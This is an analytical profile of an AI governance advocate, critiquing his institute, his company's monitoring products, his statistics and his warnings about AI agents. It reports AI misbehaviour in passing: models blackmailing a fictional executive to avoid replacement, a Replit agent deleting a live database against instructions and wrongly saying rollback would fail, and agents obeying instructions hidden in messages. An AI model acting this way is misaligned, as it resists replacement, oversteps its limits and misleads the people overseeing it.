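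Using less computing power reduces both cost and carbon emissions, but checking every answer for safety takes extra computing. Trustwise reported that customers had cut their computing costs by 80% and their carbon footprint by 64%, and that the product found 40% more safety and alignment problems than other vendors did. The announcement does not name those vendors or describe the test, and a tool can also flag more problems by raising more false alarms.

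His environmental figures were weak. He told the podcast that a typical AI model emits as much carbon as five American cars over their lifetimes. That figure comes from a University of Massachusetts Amherst study, where it applies to an automated search through many possible model designs. Training a single model in the same study emitted far less. In the launch announcement he said a ChatGPT query used 1,000 times more energy than a Google search, while the International Energy Agency's estimate that year was about ten times.

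### "From Policy to Practice"

In February 2025, after a six-month review, the institute announced that it was expanding from policy advocacy into AI tools and services. Saxena gave his reasons in a signed article, *From Policy to Practice*, on his own institute's website. Like his 2019 piece for Barclays, it appeared on the site of an organisation with a stake in the subject.

Saxena observes that companies are adopting AI quickly and struggling to balance governance with innovation. He argues that governance has mostly come after problems appear and should start earlier, through audits of models, evaluations of systems in use and monitoring of computing power. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, make this urgent. He writes that "the margin for error essentially disappears" once a system can move money or enter sensitive systems without human oversight.

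He therefore proposes tools that check AI while it runs. The main one is the Watchtower Agent, which would monitor a company's AI for compliance gaps, security weaknesses and drift (a gradual change in how a model performs). Other agents would issue digital credentials. Companies could also earn badges for security, governance, sustainability and fairness, and a forthcoming badge would score how well an AI agent withstands attack.

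The shift was smaller than the title suggests, because the institute already described its work in 2021 as building "tangible governance tools". The new part was having AI do much of the checking continuously. This makes sense because an agent that passes an assessment in January can behave differently by March, after an update or a change in the data it receives. But the monitoring agent can also make mistakes, which the institute allowed for by calling its agents "human-led" and promising to try them on its own operations first.

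The politics of AI regulation had changed too. The Responsible AI Institute's press release *From Policy to Practice* cited the revocation of the American executive order on AI and the withdrawal of the EU's AI Liability Directive. President Biden's order of October 2023 had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Europe's retreat was more limited, since the liability directive had never become law and the EU AI Act remained in force. The institute was offering to check companies against the AI Act.

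Fourteen months after promoting its benchmarks as a response to "increasing regulatory scrutiny", the institute was promoting its tools as a response to less scrutiny. Both arguments can be right, since companies need help following rules and need some discipline when there are none. But a company that is not legally required to prove compliance can skip a test it might fail. Saxena says badges would build public trust, but he does not explain why the worst companies would apply for them.

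### What the "Open Problems" paper says

Saxena rests much of his case on *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of unsolved technical questions. It describes three ways technical work can help: identifying where governance is needed, informing decisions about which measures to use, and enhancing the options, for instance by making rules easier to enforce. Saxena calls these "three core governance needs", which is a broadly fair summary. His diagnosis is also right, since the survey starts from the problem that decision-makers often lack the information and tools they need.

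He is wrong to treat the problems as a list of products to build. Reuel and colleagues call many of the tools they discuss "hypothetical and speculative" and don't claim that anyone can build them. They describe the assessment of some parts of AI systems as "more an art than a science". Their open questions include how to measure the thoroughness of an evaluation and how to evaluate AI agents, alone or in networks. Saxena cites the difficulty of evaluating agents but then promises a badge that "rigorously scores and verifies" how robust they are, so that members can deploy them confidently. Until researchers have better methods, such a badge can show only that an agent passed the available tests, which is useful to know but doesn't justify the confidence he promises.

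The survey offers no support for Saxena's most distinctive idea, the Watchtower Agent, which is meant to use AI to defend against the harms of AI. Reuel and colleagues explicitly leave out such uses. Saxena also calls monitoring computing power essential, but few of his members need the kind of monitoring the survey describes, which would help cloud companies and governments spot very large training runs. A bank that rents a chatbot has no such runs to monitor, and none of the six tools in the institute's announcement would detect them.

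Saxena calls the survey a "foundational roadmap", but Reuel and colleagues call it an incomplete catalogue. They warn against relying on technical fixes for social problems and write that solving everything on their list would not solve AI governance. They expect progress on it to strengthen governance overall, which is the best support he could draw from them. But their tools are meant to help people who make and enforce decisions. Better auditing methods, for example, help an outside auditor enforce a safety requirement, and Saxena was offering the auditing tools just as some of the requirements were disappearing.

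### The 82% failure rate

In an interview with theCUBE published in March 2025, Saxena said that AI had "an 82% failure rate" and that projects were not reaching production "because people are scared". SiliconANGLE's *Leading the way in safe AI practices* (2025) gives no source for the number, and several searches found none.

The nearest match is "over 80%", a figure that TechRepublic's *Generative AI Projects Fail Amid High Costs and Risks* reported from the think tank RAND. RAND attributed the figure to "some estimates". For its own research, it interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. The leading causes were misunderstandings about what problem to solve, poor data, a fixation on the newest technology, inadequate infrastructure and problems too hard for AI. Fear is not on that list, but the list does fit Watson's troubles at MD Anderson.

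Other surveys partly support Saxena. S&P Global (2025) found that the average organisation scrapped 46% of its trial projects before production, and listed cost, privacy and trust as significant obstacles. Budget limits and confidence in accuracy were the leading concerns, at 29%. But Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* lists poorly chosen uses and a lack of business value as the top causes, and the consultancy Deloitte, also cited by TechRepublic, blamed lack of preparation and data problems.

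Trust is therefore one obstacle among several. It matters which one dominates, because Saxena was selling what he called a "trust layer", and that won't help a project nobody needed. Doubts about accuracy may also be correct, in which case managers are right to be cautious. And not every abandoned trial is a failure. Saxena himself had told the mortgage bankers to run short, cheap projects, which a company can more easily drop if they don't work.

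### One founder, two organisations

Saxena founded and chairs the nonprofit that writes the RAISE benchmarks, and he also founded and runs Trustwise. In its launch announcement, Trustwise said that its Optimize:ai product "aligns with" those benchmarks, and the notes to theCUBE Research's podcast describe the product as helping customers adhere to them. Wider use of the benchmarks would therefore give Trustwise a larger market.

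The two organisations also share supporters. Paul Dongha of Lloyds Banking and Rajeev Ronanki of the health care company Lyric praised the benchmarks in December 2023 and Trustwise six months later. A cybersecurity executive who already advised Trustwise became an adviser to the Responsible AI Institute in 2025.

There are reasonable arguments for the arrangement. People who build checking software for banks and hospitals learn which failures happen in practice, and standards committees in many industries depend on company engineers for the same reason. The benchmarks draw on public frameworks from NIST and the international standards body ISO, which limits how far anyone could skew them towards one product, and rival vendors can meet them too. Saxena has also discussed both organisations in the same interviews, so he has not hidden the link.

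The institute has some safeguards. It calls the benchmarks "vendor and technology agnostic", and people other than Saxena have run the institute day to day, including Jeff Easley, who was appointed general manager in May 2024 (Responsible AI Institute, 2024). Its governing board has included outsiders such as Miriam Vogel, a former White House official. But Saxena was still executive chairman in June 2026, when the Responsible AI Institute (2026) described itself as independent and vendor-neutral. The institute does not explain, in that announcement or the one for the benchmarks, who makes the decision when a change to a test would help or hurt Trustwise. It may have a written policy on this, and publishing it would answer much of the criticism.

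The institute's fees create a more ordinary conflict of interest. Saxena likes to call the institute "a J.D. Power of AI", after the firm best known for ranking cars by surveying their owners. But the institute's members pay an annual fee that includes hours for having their own systems assessed and certified. The chipmaker AMD, for example, is a member and has earned one of the institute's badges.

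Research on other industries suggests that payment of this kind matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less.

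Voluntary certification can also attract less trustworthy applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman (2011) found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Sites certified by a stricter rival, BBBOnline, were slightly more trustworthy than average. Neither study concerns AI or shows that Saxena's institute has favoured anyone, but both suggest that careful checking does more to keep a certificate reliable than a promise of independence does.

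The question has become more pressing since the Responsible AI Institute (2026) opened a laboratory in November 2026 to test the kind of controls on autonomous AI that Trustwise now sells. The institute could show its independence by testing Trustwise's product there alongside competing products and publishing all the results.

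## His warnings about AI agents, late 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 Saxena was talking mostly about AI agents. That year he moderated a panel at the TEDAI conference in San Francisco, and PwC's *How do you govern AI globally?* (2026) has the transcript. He also recorded his Brave podcast episode before 9 December. The panel and the episode were both released on 18 February 2026. In 2026 he gave much the same message on the Inspired Insider podcast and on a panel at Citi's AI Summit in Menlo Park.

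### "AI is an actor"

His central claim, on the Brave podcast, was "AI is not an app. AI is an actor." An app waits for an instruction, while an agent is given a goal and works out which steps to take, which files to open and which other systems to call. Saxena said agents were starting to do everything people do at work (plan, reflect, decide, act, collaborate and remember), around the clock and in as many copies as a company wants. He therefore called them a second workforce of "digital employees". He expected them to appear on organisation charts during 2026, with a manager in charge of perhaps ten people and a hundred agents.

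Based on this comparison, he recommends that each agent have its own identity, a set of permissions and an employee handbook, meaning the company's policies in a form the agent can follow. Before launch, the agent should pass what he calls a drug test and serve a 90-day probation in simulation. After that, it should have a scorecard, an audit trail and regular appraisals, which managers would report to the board as they do for their human teams.

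Most of this is sensible, and any security department already assigns identities and permissions to ordinary software. The handbook is newer. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might try, so someone has to spell out what it must not do. Eva Nahari, a start-up's chief product officer, illustrated this at TEDAI with a homeowner who asks an agent to get rid of termites cheaply and fast, and comes home to find the house burnt down. She wanted agents to log why they acted as well as what they did. Saxena also thinks companies are bad at stating what they intend, because they have never had to do it for software.

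The comparison with employees is flawed because an agent has no job or reputation to protect, while a clerk follows the handbook partly for fear of losing her job or ending up in court. Natasha Allen, a lawyer on the panel, said that courts have been treating agents somewhat like employees or contractors, so the company can still be liable for what they do. The company therefore has to prevent bad behaviour that it might have deterred in a person. Saxena seemed to partly accept this when he told the audience that Trustwise built "the HR system for agents", then added that he was starting to think of it as a prison system, "because these things are not going to act like proper employees."

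He also exaggerated how much agents change. On the Brave podcast he said that an AI is a different thing every hour. The model inside a typical company agent stays the same until someone updates it. The agent does read, remember and have access to different things from hour to hour, but companies can control much of that. In the same answer in which he called AI an actor, he also called it "nothing but a tool" that does what people have told it to do. That description is close to his pragmatist line of 2019, and it fits Allen's account of how courts decide who pays for damage better than calling AI an actor does.

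### The control layer and guardian agents

Saxena's remedy is a control layer, software between a company and its agents that applies policies, tests behaviour and keeps records. On Inspired Insider he described Trustwise's version as three steps called assess, control and optimise. Trustwise first classifies an agent by its risk and autonomy, to determine whether the customer is building "a golf cart or an SUV or a tank". It then recommends rules from a library of more than 1,100 policies and controls, which draw on standards such as the EU AI Act. Finally, it runs a simulation to test whether the rules hold before the agent goes live. After launch, the software is supposed to check each action before the agent takes it.

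Gartner (2026) also supported matching the controls to the agent, warning in May that applying the same governance to every agent would lead to failures. For the most autonomous agents, it recommended continuous monitoring, fast rollback and circuit breakers that stop an agent when it crosses a set threshold, with people reviewing exceptions instead of every decision.

Saxena wants other AI systems to do much of the supervising. He calls them "guardian agents", a term he borrowed from Gartner. Gartner (2025) divides them into reviewers, which check what an AI system produces; monitors, which track what it does; and protectors, which can change or block its actions. The argument for them is speed and scale. Saxena said a large conglomerate had told him it would have 100,000 agents within a year, and no human team could watch that many. Few companies had close to that number. In a May 2025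 Gartner poll of 147 technology executives, only 4% had deployed more than a dozen.

A guardian agent can fail in the same way as the agent it guards. Saxena warns about "silent breaches", in which an agent appears to be doing its job while it mixes records it should keep apart or obeys instructions hidden in a message. A guardian that reads the same message might obey them too. A fixed rule is safer here, because software can block a clinic's email agent from ever sending out other patients' records without interpreting the message. Gartner's guardians combine AI with such fixed checks. Saxena emphasizes the AI, and said on the Brave podcast that the way to fix AI is through AI. When he asked Allen whether people or agents should do the supervising, she said it would take both.

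The market for guardian agents is growing, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that Gartner published its first guide to the market in February. Saxena stands to benefit from that growth. Shapefin's *Trustwise reports significant milestones in 2025 for agentic AI runtime governance* lists guardian agents among his company's products.

He sums up trustworthy AI in three questions: "Is it safe, is it efficient, and is it beneficial?" Safety covers what a system says and does. Efficiency covers energy, carbon and cost, and he counts it as part of safety because an agent in a runaway loop can use up a computing budget. He did not define "beneficial" or say who decides what qualifies. This gap is large because a collections agent that squeezes more money out of poor borrowers is beneficial to the lender. The test also omits explainability, although a few minutes later he named it, along with trust,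 as the first lesson of Watson.

### His change of mind in 2025

The TEDAI panellists had renamed their session "Will AI Kill Us?". Saxena opened it by comparing agents to thousands of copies of Chucky, the murderous doll in the *Child's Play* films, each with a knife in one hand and a credit card in the other. The credit card stands for the cloud bills an agent can run up. He believed that "all hell is going to break loose in the next two years", and said he "was not like this six months ago".

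He attributed the change to reading papers on emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour nobody designed into a model. His examples were blackmail, coercion and agents that talk to each other in a language other than English. He did not name the papers. The blackmail example probably refers to experiments Anthropic published in mid-2025, in which models from several companies threatened a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers designed the scenario so that the models had few other options. The results show that models can behave this way, but are little evidence of how often a bank's agents would.

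Some of this was less new to him than he suggested. In 2019 he had told students about Facebook's chatbots and their private language, and his Business Insider interview that year had already mentioned a murderous film doll. But at that time he was mostly worried about biased algorithms and the people using them, and he told readers not to worry about Skynet. By 2025 he was worried about the systems themselves. He said AI was a safety problem rather than a security problem, and he now called it "alien intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence because nobody knows how it will evolve.

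His remedy did not expand to match his warnings. A control layer can restrain the agents of the company that buys it, but not a criminal's agents or a model that misbehaves inside the laboratory training it. If Saxena means "alien intelligence" literally, those are the most worrying cases. But the panel spent much of the session discussing contracts, audits and company policy.

### Longer lives and new wealth

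At the same event Saxena promised "tremendous" abundance. He said that within ten years AI would extend human lifespans by 10 to 15 years and that exoskeletons would help care for old people. On the Brave podcast he said that within five years many companies with fewer than ten employees would be worth over a billion dollars, and that the next decade would produce more millionaires than the last two centuries.

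His promise about lifespans is hard to believe on his timetable. Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries has risen by roughly two or three years a decade since the nineteenth century, so he was forecasting about five times the usual pace. He expected the gain to come from personal monitoring, "a chat GPT for your body" that would tell people which seven things to do for their liver and heart. But people often know what would be good for them and don't do it, like the parents in his Dallas asthma example who never used their vouchers. AI could lengthen lives in other ways, most obviously through new drugs, but those would still need time for trials.

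Saxena told the TEDAI audience that his biggest concern, after the risk of harm, was equal access. He wanted a girl in Nairobi to have the same AI as a girl in New York. He said electricity had taken 50 years to reach most countries south of the equator, and he hoped AI would spread faster because the networks already exist.

The promises and the warnings are compatible, because an agent that can work unsupervised for a week can do a lot of good or a lot of damage. Together they also suit his business, as his pragmatist position did in 2019.

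### What government should do

Jenn Kosar, who leads PwC's work on assurance for AI, told Saxena there were "maybe not as many Chuckys out there" as he thought, referring to organisations. She said the people she deals with were more willing to build in safeguards than he might expect, and the largest companies told her this brought better returns and happier customers. This doesn't contradict his claim about agents, which can misbehave even at a conscientious company. Kosar made an exception for the start-ups that often lack the money or motive for checks and build some of the scarier systems.

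Rajeev Ronanki, chief executive of the health payments company Lyric, wanted minimal government involvement. He argued that each industry should set its own safety rules and that the United States could not risk slowing down in a race with other countries. He would be strict about AI in treating patients, but he thought American health administration already wastes about a trillion dollars, so AI could not make it much worse and companies should "go faster even if it's not entirely safe". Administration, which is Lyric's business, is not so easy to separate from treatment. In one of Saxena's own examples on Inspired Insider, an agent mixes up records and sends a patient to the wrong specialist.

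Then a woman in the audience said the panel was talking as if everybody were a good agent. She said corporations had often shown they were not, and that government was for sale to the highest bidder, and asked what anyone could realistically do. Saxena passed the question to Allen, who said people should act through states, regulators and companies rather than wait for Washington. Saxena called it a great question and moved on. States and regulators can compel companies to act, but the rest of Allen's answer relies on the companies the questioner distrusted, and Allen had admitted earlier that without incentives or requirements everyone has to be altruistic.

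He ended the session with three tasks for government:

1. Set clear and fair frameworks for what good AI looks like. He said government "doesn't have to regulate" but should set a target.
2. Encourage more collaboration between industry and government.
3. Use its position as the biggest buyer of technology, with purchasing rules that give start-ups a chance as well as firms with political access.

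None of these proposals would stop a company that acts in bad faith. Purchasing has the most force, because a government can refuse to buy unsafe systems. But Saxena presented it as a way to let start-ups sell to government, and his own start-up could benefit. The proposals are much less strict than what he asked for in 2023, when he wanted AI regulated like nuclear power.

A target without enforcement doesn't fit his own reading of history either. He told the panel that technology becomes safer through enforcement or disasters, and that enforcement was declining. His favourite comparisons were seat belts, which American law has required in new cars since the 1960s, and highways, which governments paid for. If he is right about the history, AI would become safer under such a target only after disasters. He predicted "a lot of chernobyls of AI" on the Brave podcast.

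### Checking his evidence

Saxena said on the Brave podcast that less than 5% of AI projects reach production, according to an MIT report, because companies are starting to realise that AI is an actor. The report does not support the number or the explanation. Wiblin (2026) reviewed it and found that 60% of the organisations surveyed had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into production, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. To count as a success, a tool also had to produce a marked and sustained gain in productivity or profit within six months.

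The 5% appears to come from 52 interviews, which would make it two or three companies. The main obstacle was an unwillingness to adopt new tools, and the report recommended the kind of agent software its own authors were developing. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) argued that the market had misread the report as an indictment of AI as a whole. The consultancy ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found a higher success rate, with 31% of the uses it studied in full production, double the share a year earlier. Saxena's figure is no more reliable than the 82% failure rate he had quoted in March.

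The MIT report also found that staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used tools like ChatGPT for work, even though these tools give poor explanations for their answers. That doesn't fit well with his Watson lesson about trust and explanation.

He also told Brave's listeners that, according to Gartner, 80% of "AI risks and disasters" by the end of 2026 would come from internal misalignment rather than outside attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *Gartner Market Guide* reproduces the original prediction, from February 2025, that through 2026 "at least 80% of unauthorized AI transactions" will come from internal breaches of company policy involving "information oversharing, unacceptable use or misguided AI behavior".

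Saxena changed this in two ways. An unauthorised transaction can be as small as an employee pasting a client's details into a chatbot, and a thousand of those may do less harm than one successful attack. Only the last of Gartner's three categories resembles misalignment, while the other two can be the fault of staff. The prediction is, in any case, an analyst's opinion. The security company DTEX (2026) reports that Gartner has since issued a version about AI agents that runs through 2028.

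His third and strongest piece of evidence is a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. Saxena told Inspired Insider that the database held over 2,500 records. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* gives 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, or about 2,400 in total. Saxena did not mention that the data was recovered. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent wrongly reported that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin restored the data by hand.

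Saxena offered the Replit incident as an example of a silent breach, but it was hardly silent, since Lemkin noticed the loss and Replit's chief executive responded publicly. It does show that a handbook isn't enough, because the agent broke a clear written instruction. Replit's fixes included separating test databases from live ones, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These are controls on what an agent can reach and do, as Saxena recommends, and none of them requires a guardian agent.

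### Who launched the health-care trust score

On the Brave podcast, Saxena announced that the Responsible AI Institute would launch the world's first trust score for agents on 9 December, "in collaboration with NHS England" and the University of Cambridge. He compared it to the FICO score that American lenders use to judge borrowers.

The launch took place that day as part of a project called TrustX Health. The Responsible AI Institute's *New national Agentic AI initiative launched for health and care* (2025) names four partners: the institute, Cambridge's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Lab, the health charity The King's Fund, and Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, one of 15 regional networks that NHS England set up in 2013. Digital Health's *Initiative launched for the safe use of agentic AI* (2025) names the same four, but CHIA, the Cambridge centre that houses the lab, also lists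 NHS England South East, a regional arm of the national body. Saxena therefore had some basis for what he said, but he made a regional partnership sound like a national endorsement.

The Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX* page describes the score itself as the institute's work and credits the institute with curating "1,100+ AI governance controls". Saxena gives the same number for Trustwise's library, which is another reason to want a clear distinction between his two organisations.

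The launch event included a demonstration of the score and a discussion of how to develop it further, so the score was still unfinished. An assessment begins with a declaration about the system, maps the system against governance rules, evaluates it on several dimensions, then calculates a score and may award a badge. The badge needs renewing, which is a good way to deal with changes in agents. The comparison with FICO is premature. Credit scores are useful because lenders can check them against the repayment records of millions of people, and nobody yet has a comparable record of which agents caused harm. Founders of health technology companies are also helping to design TrustX, which would score products like theirs.

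### How his forecasts about agents are doing

Saxena predicted that agents would work for 40 hours without stopping by the end of 2026. He put the current figure at seven hours on the Brave podcast and almost 20 at TEDAI. He was right about the most advanced agents, since teams of them have now worked on single projects for days. But he told the TEDAI audience that a "typical agent" would reach 40 hours, and the best laboratories' results are poor evidence of what an ordinary company's agents do. Hours are also a crude measure, because an agent stuck in one of the runaway loops he describes could run for a long time without doing useful work.

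He expected a "massive pullback" in the enthusiasm for agents too. On the podcast he thought companies would stay stuck in pilots for another 12 to 18 months, and at TEDAI he asked for a show of hands on whether a reckoning would come within 18 months. Ronanki was certain of a bust but thought it could take two or three years. Saxena's timeframe runs to about spring 2027, so he could still be right. The signs from 2026 point to caution more than retreat. *AI adoption, agentic security and build vs buy*, Citi's account of its summit (Purushotham, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026), describes strong interest in agents "tempered by realism". In July, Gartner (2026) was still forecasting that agents would put $234 billion of spending on business software at risk.

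His forecast that all hell would break loose covers the period to late 2027 and is too vague to score. Sands (2026) reports in *Citi AI Summit 2026* that his panel predicted a significant rise in high-profile incidents over the following year, but does not attribute the prediction to any one panellist. All three panellists came from companies that sell AI security or safety products. In a milder forecast from April, Gartner (2026) expects 25% of companies' generative AI applications to have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. That would be a substantial increase, but most applications would still have fewer than five a year.

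Saxena's weakest claims are about general AI. On the Brave podcast he asked why anyone would expect a single AI to master plumbing and everything else, and said the future was "narrow AGI", deep in one domain. But the strongest systems of 2026 are general-purpose models, and the same model can write software, prove new theorems and explain a blood test to a patient. His point is stronger as advice to companies. Purushotham and colleagues report that many large firms have no detailed record of how they do their work. Even a model that knows a lot about banking still has to learn how a particular bank approves a loan.
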